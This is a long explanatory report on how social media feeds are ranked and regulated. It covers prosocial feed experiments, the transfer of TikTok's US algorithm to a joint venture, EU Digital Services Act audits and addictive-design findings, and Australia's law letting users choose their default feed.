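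Many participants dropped out. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The research team reports that treated and control participants answered the later surveys at almost the same rate. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have created a false effect, but the people who stayed may still be unusual. The sample also leaned left, with 62% Democrats.

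The hardest objection to answer with data is that researchers chose the values. They decided that moral outrage should count against a post, even though outrage at real corruption may be justified. A rule that mentions neither party can also affect them unequally. In the X experiment, 34% of political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds.

Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. They also drew their survey questions from earlier research and held an open competition to choose the rankings. William Brady, who led the Bluesky experiment, told Kellogg Insight in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that his feed makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out people's influence. Yet Northwestern University describes the feed as designed to make toxic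 posts less likely to appear. Even a rule based only on how often people post would reflect a judgment about whose voice should count.

Ranking by engagement also reflects values, so the feeds were not neutral before the researchers changed them. But their success should worry anyone who distrusts the people running a platform, because Piccardi and colleagues made one group colder towards its opponents as easily as they made another warmer, and most participants did not notice the change.

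Letting users choose would answer part of this objection. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and others that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would offer prosocial feeds to Bluesky users. If people choose such a feed knowing its purpose and keep using it, that will be better evidence that they want it than any of these experiments has provided.

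## The transfer of TikTok's US recommendation algorithm

Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X showed that whoever orders a feed can make its users feel slightly warmer or colder towards their political opponents. American politicians had long feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's feed to influence people, and in 2024 Congress tried to prevent this by forcing a change of owner. An algorithm chooses almost all the short videos in TikTok's "For You" feed, so the accounts a user follows matter less than on X. The algorithm belongs to TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, whose engineers developed and maintained it in China.

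### What the 2024 law required

Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, no company could distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance gave up control. According to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a sale would count only if the president determined that it ended control by a foreign adversary and ruled out any "operational relationship" between the US app and ByteDance, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. ByteDance could keep a stake of less than 20%.

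The Act replaced the owner but does not specify what the feed should optimise, so the new owner sets the ranking formula. The 1984 airline rule instead restricted the formula and let the airlines keep their booking systems.

### The evidence of manipulation

Congress worried that China could collect Americans' data and covertly change what they saw. The evidence for the first worry was better. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* recounts that engineers in China had access to US users' data, and that ByteDance confirmed its employees had accessed journalists' data during an internal investigation.

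The evidence about content was patchier. In 2019 The Guardian reported on internal guidelines suggesting that TikTok censored topics such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence, according to *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Those guidelines were for moderators, so they are little evidence of how the algorithm ranked videos. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute compared the number of posts under sixty hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, and concluded that TikTok was probably suppressing some subjects. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, object that the comparison did not account for the platforms' different ages and audiences; an older platform has had more time to collect posts about an old controversy.

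A more careful study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), ran 323 experiments with automated accounts posing as users and found that the feed leaned towards Republican content while ByteDance still controlled it. As on X, a feed that only predicts engagement could lean the same way, so the finding doesn't show that anyone in Beijing wanted the Republicans to win.

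The Supreme Court upheld the Act in January 2025 without deciding whether the fear of manipulation could justify it. It held that keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China was sufficient justification, and that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Users who challenged the law argued that concern about data could not explain why it banned cooperation on the algorithm. The Court answered that ByteDance trained the algorithm on US users' data and had refused to stop sending that data to China. The government did not have to prove that China had already exploited the data, only that it reasonably expected China to do so.

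Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result and was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's other reason, preventing covert content manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. The Court therefore did not find that China had manipulated the feed.

### Who controls what in the joint venture

ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline when the deadline passed, and President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing the law while his officials negotiated. Axios' *Inside Trump's deal to save TikTok* (2025) explains that an outright sale of the algorithm would have stopped ByteDance from running TikTok in other countries. The negotiators instead planned for ByteDance to copy the algorithm and lease the copy to a new American company.

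That company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over on 22 January 2026. The private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investment fund MGX each hold 15%. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok's new ownership structure doesn't solve security concerns for Americans* points out that ByteDance, with 19.9%, is the largest single shareholder. Other investors, including Michael Dell's family office, share the remaining 35.1%. The board has seven directors, most of them American, including TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, and one director each from Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX. The venture's chief executive and head of security both used to work for TikTok.

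The table combines the terms in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* with an account of the licence by Legis1, a political news service. Legis1's account draws on an analysis by the Congressional Research Service.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Protecting US users' data | Joint venture, on Oracle's servers |
| Reviewing the source code | Joint venture, with Oracle's help |
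| Deciding content moderation policy | Joint venture |
| "Retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US data | Joint venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and marketing | TikTok's global business |
| Making the US app work with TikTok elsewhere | TikTok's global business |
| Owning the algorithm's intellectual property | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the venture |

The commercial powers matter because TikTok, as the Supreme Court noted, promotes and demotes some content to advance its business objectives. Gordon (2026) reports in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that TikTok earns a commission when a video leads someone to buy from its shop, which already accounts for almost a fifth of US sales through social media. If the US feed showed more shopping videos, any extra commission would go to TikTok's global business. Gordon also cites a Bloomberg report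 that the venture may pay ByteDance up to half of its US profits for the licence. ByteDance could therefore lose the power to set the objective and still profit from one that favours sales. The venture's announcement does not identify who decides how much a likely purchase counts in the ranking.

### Why retraining does not change the objective

If TikTok ranks videos by a weighted sum of predictions, as X ranks posts, retraining changes only the predictions. The weights, any separate filters and the choice of what to predict stay the same unless someone changes them too.

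TikTok's formula isn't public, so this example uses an invented one, which adds the chance that a user finishes a video to five times the chance that she buys the product in it. Video A is a local news report with no product for sale, and video B demonstrates a blender.

| What changes | Score of video A | Score of video B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.60 | B |
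| The model, retrained on US data | 0.50 | 0.30 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.40 | A |
| The weight on purchases, cut from 5 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.42 | A |

In the second row, Americans are less likely to buy blenders than the old model predicted, so the news report moves up, although the feed gives a purchase the same weight as before. The objective changes only in the third row, but the user sees the same order in the second and third rows.

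Retraining could still remove some kinds of manipulation. If someone had trained the old model to underrate videos about Tibet, a new model trained from scratch on sound data would not have that fault, although one that continued the old model's training might. But retraining would not affect a separate rule that hid those videos after scoring. The US data also comes from people using the feed that ByteDance built, so if that feed rarely showed a topic, the new model has few reactions to it to learn from.

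In May 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the venture's chief executive to ask whether the retraining covered the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, which data it used and when it would finish (Markey, 2026). He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would continue to oversee it.

The other safeguard, code review, is a huge task. Markey cites a Justice Department official's 2024 estimate that TikTok's algorithms contain two billion lines of code, which Oracle expected to take three years to review. That is about 1.8 million lines a day. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, earlier attempts to check the app for security flaws stalled because of the amount of code.

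The same official also doubted that reading the code could establish whether TikTok would use a feature for commercial or malicious ends. The code for a rule that demotes videos of street protests would be identical whether the rule was meant to please advertisers or to hide the protests. Markey adds the case of an urgent security fix from ByteDance that also contains a hidden change to the ranking. The venture would have to choose between protecting users immediately and checking the code properly. If TikTok's engineers can change weights in the live feed without new software, as X's can, even a complete review of the code would miss those changes.

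An outsider trying to tell whether the objective had changed would need the lists of predictions, weights and filters from before and after the transfer, and a record of who had altered them. They would also need the licence, because it may limit what the venture can alter. An outsider with access to both systems could also run the same requests through each, swapping one part at a time as in the table. If the retrained model produced today's feed when combined with the old weights and filters, the objective would be the same as before.

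### What outsiders have found since the transfer

Within days of the transfer, users accused the new owners of censorship. Many could not post videos criticising Trump or the immigration agency ICE, or found that nobody was watching the videos they did post. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression and ordered an investigation. The venture blamed a power cut at a data centre.

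In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, eight academics compared posts and views from before and after the transfer. They used more than 100,000 videos, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). On 25 January, posts mentioning ICE or Trump fell almost to zero, but so did posts mentioning recipes or the Oscars, and posting recovered about a day later. A power cut explains this pattern much better than political censorship does. The researchers could not rule out a change to the recommender or the suppression of a small number of posts. Their data ended a week after the transfer, and the venture may not have retrained the algorithm by then.

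Ibrahim and Girmay looked for suppression in April 2026 by recording the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour. They found no gap in reach between the two sides of each dispute when they reduced each account to a single figure. When they instead treated each of their 556,946 hourly readings as independent evidence, one side seemed to reach far fewer people than the other, with odds against chance of more than 10¹⁴⁰ to one. But a video's views change little from one hour to the next, so most of those readings add no information. The side that had looked suppressed had larger accounts, which get fewer views per follower, and on Israel and Palestine it posted mostly in Arabic.

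This is good evidence against heavy suppression of one side, but milder suppression remains possible. Videos opposing Trump or supporting the Palestinians drew more reactions per view than those on the other side. A feed that promotes videos with more reactions might be expected to show them to more people, yet they reached no more people than the others. As Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge, strong engagement therefore doesn't rule out a penalty, and only TikTok's internal logs could separate the effects of ranking from those of audience behaviour.

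Neither study compares what the feed recommended to similar users under the two owners. Researchers could use the 2024 election audit as a baseline and repeat it with the same kinds of automated accounts, but they would have to allow for the different political news. Even if they found a shift, they could not tell from it whether the model or the weights had changed.

The federal government has accepted that the venture is independent of ByteDance. A 2022 law banned TikTok from government devices if ByteDance, or a company "owned" by ByteDance, developed or provided it. In July 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which interprets "owned" as "controlled", so ByteDance's 19.9% stake doesn't count as ownership. Vought (2026) lifted the ban on 10 August in *Rescission of M-23-13*. Techdirt's *Government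 Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked this interpretation of "owned".

The opinion is weaker on the algorithm. The lawyers reasoned that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app because the venture was retraining, testing and updating its recommendation algorithm. But retraining adjusts the numbers a model has learnt and can leave all of ByteDance's code in place. The lawyers did not discuss the licence, and they took the facts about retraining and independence from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. In that letter, the general counsel also assured the government that ByteDance's staff could not directly access US users' data. But *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) found that TikTok's 2026 privacy policy drops a limit in the old one, which let other companies in its corporate group access data remotely only "as needed".

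### Whether a new owner is enough

The best argument for the transfer is that ByteDance loses the power to give orders as an owner. While ByteDance owned all of TikTok, it could dismiss an American manager who refused to change the feed, and the Chinese government could pressure it. ByteDance now holds 19.9% of the venture's shares, too few to replace the board. This loss of control is also the main difference from Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier proposal to store US data with Oracle, set up an independent board and let officials inspect the code. The US government had judged ByteDance's proposals inadequate, so if the new arrangement is safer, most of the improvement must come from the change in ownership.

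Critics of China reply that ByteDance does not need votes to have influence. Semafor's *TikTok’s deal to divest US operations fails to satisfy China hawks* reports their concern that Beijing could still manipulate an algorithm licensed from ByteDance. Markey considers the licence the kind of continuing relationship that Congress meant to forbid. How much influence the licence gives ByteDance depends on terms that neither side has published. ByteDance could have considerable control over the feed if the licence depended on its regular updates, but would have little if it supplied only a one-off copy.

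According to the Trump administration, the venture runs the algorithm and trusted American security partners monitor it. Oracle, the partner named in the announcement, owns 15% of the venture and has a seat on its board, so it would profit from the feed it monitors. The venture has also promised audits by outside experts of its privacy and cybersecurity, but not of what the feed optimises.

Other critics think the deal only gave the same power to different people. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argues that the deal worsened the main problems people had with TikTok. In an earlier letter to Trump, Markey accused the president of using TikTok and its users as pawns for political victories, and noted Oracle's links to a longtime Trump supporter. Nobody has shown that the new owners have manipulated the feed. But the case against ByteDance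 also rested mostly on what it could do, and it would be inconsistent to demand proof of manipulation only when the owner is American.

ByteDance has no First Amendment rights for what it does abroad, while the Supreme Court treats an American company's selection of content as speech. The Constitution would therefore probably protect the venture's owners if they decided to favour one political party. The 2024 law gives users no way to find out about such favouritism and no remedy against it. The law also does not address TikTok in other countries, including those of the European Union, where regulators have opened proceedings against the company under the Digital Services Act.

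The Good Authority researchers want platforms to let outsiders study their recommendation algorithms. They also warn that if a platform keeps its algorithm secret, people may accuse it of helping the government whatever it does, which gives it less to lose by actually helping.

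## Risk assessments and audits under the EU Digital Services Act

American law changed TikTok's owner and let the new owner set the feed's objective. The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves ownership alone but requires companies to explain their ranking, look for harm it may cause, reduce that harm and pay an outside firm to check their compliance. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces those duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

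### What the Act requires of a recommender

The duties in the table bear on a recommender's objective. Only Article 27 also applies to platforms below the 45 million threshold.

| Article | Duty | Who acts | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of the ranking and any options for changing them | Platform | Platform | Anyone who reads the terms and conditions |
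| 34 and 35 | Assess the service's "systemic risks" every year and reduce them | Platform | Platform | The Commission, and later the public in an edited version |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audit firm that the platform hires | Platform | The Commission, and later the public in an edited version |
| 38 | Offer a ranking that does not rely on profiling | Platform | Platform | Users who select it |
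| 40 | Give researchers data for studying systemic risks | Platform, plus a national regulator that vets researchers who want internal data | Researchers and their funders pay for the study | Researchers see the data, and the public sees what they publish |

According to Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, a platform must explain at least the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees. It must also give reasons for their relative importance, but it does not have to disclose their numerical weights. The 1984 airline rule went further by letting anyone ask for the weight of every criterion.

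Articles 34 and 35 of the Act come closest to regulating a recommender's objective. A company must consider how its recommender contributes to systemic risks, which include threats to elections, fundamental rights, children and users' physical and mental wellbeing. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which may include adapting the recommender.

None of these articles requires a platform to optimise for a particular objective. A company may rank videos by predicted viewing time if it describes that criterion, manages the risks and offers an alternative without profiling. The alternative can also rank by engagement. The European Parliament's summary describes it as a system for recommending content that is not based on users' profiling, so a feed that showed everyone the week's most-watched videos would qualify.

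Article 40 could let outsiders study effects that a published list of criteria does not reveal, but access is in dispute. In October 2025 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Daher (2026) reports in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* that TikTok replied that easing its safeguards would put the Act in direct tension with EU data protection law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules.

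### What the auditors checked

Nineteen services published the first audit reports at the end of 2024. Each had chosen and paid its own auditor, as Article 37 requires (quoted in Prighter's *Independent audit*). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the reports. The accountancy firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers worked from the public versions, without the confidential annexes, so they could judge only what the auditors publicly reported doing.

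Article 27 requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking to let users switch between them. YouTube's auditor changed the options, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that a user's choices influence the main parameters, but the report does not give the size of the influence. An option that cut the share of football videos from 30% to 29% would change the recommendations, but the viewer would hardly notice. EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram, which are nearly identical, confirmed only that users could easily find the options and change them.

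KPMG could not establish whether TikTok's options had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period, because it lacked "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made to the recommender systems". Solarova and colleagues see this as a structural limit. Auditors took their methods from financial reporting, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. A recommender keeps learning from new data while engineers adjust it, so a test result is weak evidence of how it will behave a few months later.

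Part of the problem is record-keeping, though. If TikTok had stored each version of the system and repeated the same test after every significant change, its auditor would have had most of the missing evidence.

TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite comparable difficulties. A platform that chooses its own auditor has little reason to prefer the more candid firm, whereas the airlines that checked Sabre's rankings had the opposite incentive.

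Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found larger gaps. EY gave no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessments, and KPMG gave none on TikTok's, because the Commission was already investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits auditors to withhold a conclusion for this reason. As a result, the audits offered no opinion on assessments that the Commission later criticised. FTI Consulting continued its audit of X despite a similar investigation into the platform, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments.

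The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's agreement with Meta excluded legal opinions and left it to Meta to define ambiguous terms. For instance, the Act's rule on advertising to children applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta took this to mean the user's stated age, and EY audited it on that basis. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all added disclaimers about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY offered no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems".

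Audit results were better in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds no negative opinions on recommender systems, compared with 13% to 25% a year earlier, depending on the provision. Many platforms still explained too little about how these systems weight their criteria. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, 30% of services received a clean opinion, 43% a positive one with comments and 9% a negative one, while auditors could not reach a conclusion on the rest. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in describing them as progress. The better results may reflect real improvement, but they could also arise if companies had learnt which documents auditors ask for.

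Critics are mostly right that audits check paperwork, but there are exceptions. EY compared YouTube's code and internal documentation with its public description of the ranking and found that the main parameters matched, a check no outsider could have made. In the second round, an auditor gave one platform a negative opinion on manipulative design because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. The law already allows rigorous audits, since auditors have a right to all relevant data and the Commission's audit rules permit them to test algorithms whenever they wish.

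### Three ways to audit an objective

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents and code | Which criteria and weights the system contains, and sometimes why the company chose them | How the system behaves with live data, and what it does to users |
| Testing with artificial accounts | How the feed responds to a particular kind of behaviour | Effects on people, and the reason for the response |
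| Running experiments inside the platform | What a change in the ranking does to real users | Why the company chose the ranking, and any effect it did not measure |

Suppose an auditor suspects that a video feed rewards long viewing so strongly that it keeps unhappy people watching sad videos. She might find a large weight on predicted viewing time in the code, and she might learn from the company's emails whether staff knew about the problem, much as prosecutors learned the purpose of Practice Fusion's alert.

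However, a company's descriptions of its own system can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be assessing the system using false information.

That study caught the error by using artificial accounts, and Solarova and colleagues want audits to use them routinely. Our auditor could create 200 accounts with the same stated age and country. Half would watch sad videos to the end and skip the others, and half would watch every video for the same length of time. If sad videos made up 40% of the first group's feed after an hour and 5% of the second group's, she would know that lingering on sad videos brings more of them. She would not know whether the company wanted long sessions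 or took lingering as a sign of interest. She also could not measure harm, because artificial accounts have no moods that could worsen. The result may also depend on details such as the length of each session, and the next change to the feed can make it outdated.

Measuring harm requires studying real people. A platform can randomly give some users a ranking that ignores viewing time and compare their behaviour, sleep or survey answers with everyone else's. Unlike researchers with a browser extension, the platform can include people who use the app on their phones. Companies run such experiments constantly and normally decide what to measure and whether to publish the results.

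One of TikTok's experiments shows both the value of this evidence and the ethical difficulty of gathering it. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal company review, cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death cannot establish what the feed contributed, but comparing the control group with users who received the changes could show whether they protected people. Regulators and researchers have good reason to ask for results like these, because they already exist and analysing them puts no further users at risk.

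### The findings on addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's design broke the Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new content feeds their urge to keep scrolling and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode".

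The Commission alleged that TikTok had mishandled this risk. It said TikTok's risk assessment had left out signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. It also said that the app's time-management tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

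The findings against Meta on 10 July covered the same four features on Instagram and Facebook, with much the same reasoning. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that Meta disregarded how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission wanted Meta to turn autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing before any decision.

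Most of these changes would not affect how the feed ranks posts. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if switching off autoplay cut a feed's moreishness from 0.9 to 0.8, a user would view four unwanted posts per visit instead of nine, but the feed would still select the same posts in the same order. Only the demand for a less engagement-oriented recommender concerns the objective, and the Commission has not said publicly how a company would know it had complied.

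The Commission seems to have more evidence than it has made public. It says it used internal data, the companies' own risk reports, scientific research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. A spokesperson also said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. The figure is worrying, but it does not separate the effect of the design from the appeal of the videos, as an experiment that switched off infinite scroll for some users would.

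### From the app's design to its ranking

A third case directly concerns the feed's objective. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes". According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and that they knew of no earlier case anywhere.

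Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. One official said the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, the same reason X gives for withholding its spam instructions. TikTok can examine the evidence against it, but other researchers cannot yet check the investigators' work.

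According to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach. In a formula like X's, no longer relying on viewing time would mean setting the weight on predicted viewing time to zero. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it already gives users direct control.

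Explicit preferences would probably be a better guide than viewing time for someone who lingers on videos she would rather not see, but they would not protect someone with an eating disorder who sincerely asks for dieting videos.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not made a final decision, accepted commitments or imposed a fine in any of these three cases. It did make some commitments by Meta legally binding on 30 November, but these concern reports of illegal content and appeals against moderation (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out.

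The fine against X came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, decisions on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027, and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, and court appeals would follow. Even then, the Commission would depend partly on auditors. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, a company that has broken these rules must draw up an action plan and commit to an independent audit of how it carried out the plan. The Commission has stronger tools of its own, since it can inspect a company's premises and order access to its databases and algorithms.

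### How far the Commission may go

The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Act neither defines nor expressly prohibits addictive design. Its recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions, and Article 35 lists adapting a service's design and recommender among the possible measures. The dispute is over whether this allows the Commission to demand a particular change.

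Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the duty to manage systemic risks probably does not allow the Commission to punish companies for leaving autoplay on by default. A public authority may punish only a breach of a rule that was clear in advance, and no company could have worked out from that duty that autoplay had to be off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design after a public consultation, but has not. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do warn against manipulative design, so the companies had some notice where children are concerned. The article also expects the findings to serve mainly as a starting point for negotiation. Meta or TikTok could propose a redesign and the Commission could make it binding, in which case no court would rule on whether the original demand was lawful.

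Others read the law more favourably. An earlier article on Verfassungsblog (2026) said that the February findings might greatly improve users' wellbeing. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the cases but finds enforcement too slow, because it starts from the platforms' own risk reports and regulators must prove that those reports fall short. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

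Dittmer and the sceptical lawyers want opposite results, but both complain that there is no written standard. Without one, a company cannot know what to change, an auditor has nothing firm to measure the company against, and the Commission has to build each case from the beginning.

A written standard would add to another worry, that officials will come to choose what people see. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that the Commission is turning from a regulator into a market participant, and that less engaging feeds could hurt advertisers and the small businesses that use those feeds to find customers. Critics in the United States object on free speech grounds. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, Vice-President JD Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, and members of Congress have since called the Act a foreign censorship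 threat.

Commission officials respond, correctly, that the TikTok case is not about removing content, but this does not fully answer the objection. The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, on the theory that repetition makes them harmful. Somebody then has to decide which subjects are harmful when repeated. A limit on sad videos might also restrict videos about recovering from depression, and a government that can add subjects to the list of limited topics could later add protests.

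Regulating which signals a platform uses to rank posts is safer in this respect than regulating which subjects it shows. A rule that TikTok must ignore viewing time would apply equally to videos about dieting, football and elections, and no official would have to judge any of them. Such a rule can still change the political mix of a feed, as happened when Milli and colleagues re-sorted Twitter feeds, but in that case users' own survey answers determined which posts were ranked lower.

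In September 2026 the Commission proposed a rule of this kind for children. Its KIDS Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired it. Much would depend on the word "solely", because a formula that gave viewing time a weight of 100 and a child's stated preferences a weight of 1 would not rely solely on engagement but would produce almost the same feed as before.

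## Australia's feed-choice law and the controls given to users

The European Commission wants TikTok to change how it ranks videos for everybody. Australia has passed a law that should let each user over 16 choose whether a social media app opens on the platform's recommendations or on posts from accounts they follow. Users who dislike the platform's objective could then avoid it, while the platform kept the same objective for everyone else.

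### What Parliament passed

The Digital Duty of Care law cleared Parliament on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports votes of 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, where the Labor government needed the Greens' support. Most of the law is about reducing foreseeable risks of serious harm, and it covers games and AI chatbots as well as social media. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, will enforce it.

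The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced the feed choice in September under the name "My Feed, My Way". In *My feed, My Way*, they said platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of two default feeds, one that includes personalised recommendations and one that shows the friends and creators they follow.

The word "default" matters because many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return the user to recommendations on her next visit. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) suggests testing whether an app still opens on the following feed on Saturday if she chose it on Friday.

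The choice depends on rules that the minister has yet to make. The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, would let the minister require "specified online services" to provide "specified user empowerment tools", which give users some control over how a service's features work for them. The law firm Mallesons (2026) says providers would have to implement these tools "as directed by the Minister". GeekRadar reports that the communications department is consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work.

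Those rules will have to specify what happens when someone closes the notification without answering. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Wells rejected a system in which recommendations stay off until the user asks for them. According to Information Age, the government described its plan as neither "opt in" nor "opt out" because the tools would provide both options. But if people who don't answer get the recommended feed, the plan works as an opt-out for them.

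The announcement also doesn't specify the order of posts in the following feed, only which accounts supply them, so a platform could rank the posts by predicted engagement and still match the description. The September draft doesn't settle this. Under its definition, a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account, which includes the list of accounts the user follows. A plain following feed therefore meets the definition too, and the rules will need a narrower one to tell the two feeds apart.

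The duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition. Under the draft, a platform that failed to provide a required tool would breach the duty itself, so the largest penalties would apply. The maximum is now the greater of A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, and a court decides the amount. The Greens won the turnover-based figure in return for their votes. They also secured a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*).

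### Three degrees of control

An off switch is the simplest control a platform can offer. Platforms can also let users adjust the recommendations or let somebody else do the ranking.

| Control | What the user decides | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Turning recommendations off | Which accounts supply the posts | The order of the posts, what to remove and where to put advertisements |
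| Adjusting the recommendations | Which topics or accounts to see more or less often | What the ranking predicts, and the weight of each prediction |
| Replacing the ranking | Whose ranking to use, or her own if she can build one | Moderation, and whether to allow outside rankings at all |

Turning recommendations off replaces the operator's objective with a fixed rule, usually to show the newest posts first. This rule has its own bias, toward accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, of which 49 post twice a day and one posts 40 times. That one account supplies 40 of her 138 daily posts, or 29%, even if she likes it no better than the others. *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026) makes the general point that a chronological feed still applies rules about what to include and in what order.

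Adjusting the recommendations gives the user finer control but usually leaves the objective unchanged. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" tool, which Meta launched in December 2025, lists the topics that the system predicts a user will like in short videos, and lets her ask for more or less of each. A feed that ranks videos by predicted viewing time might predict that she will watch a celebrity video for three minutes, a furious argument about cycling for two, and a guide to repairing a bicycle for one. If she asks for fewer celebrities and the system halves that video's score, the argument moves to first place. The repair guide stays last, though it may be what she wanted, because the feed still ranks videos by predicted viewing time.

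More ambitious controls could let users influence the ranking's objective. Angus and colleagues suggest letting users nominate sources they particularly value, or letting them directly control what the ranking optimizes for. The browser tool by Kolluri and others, which reranks a feed by values such as wisdom, shows that this is technically possible.

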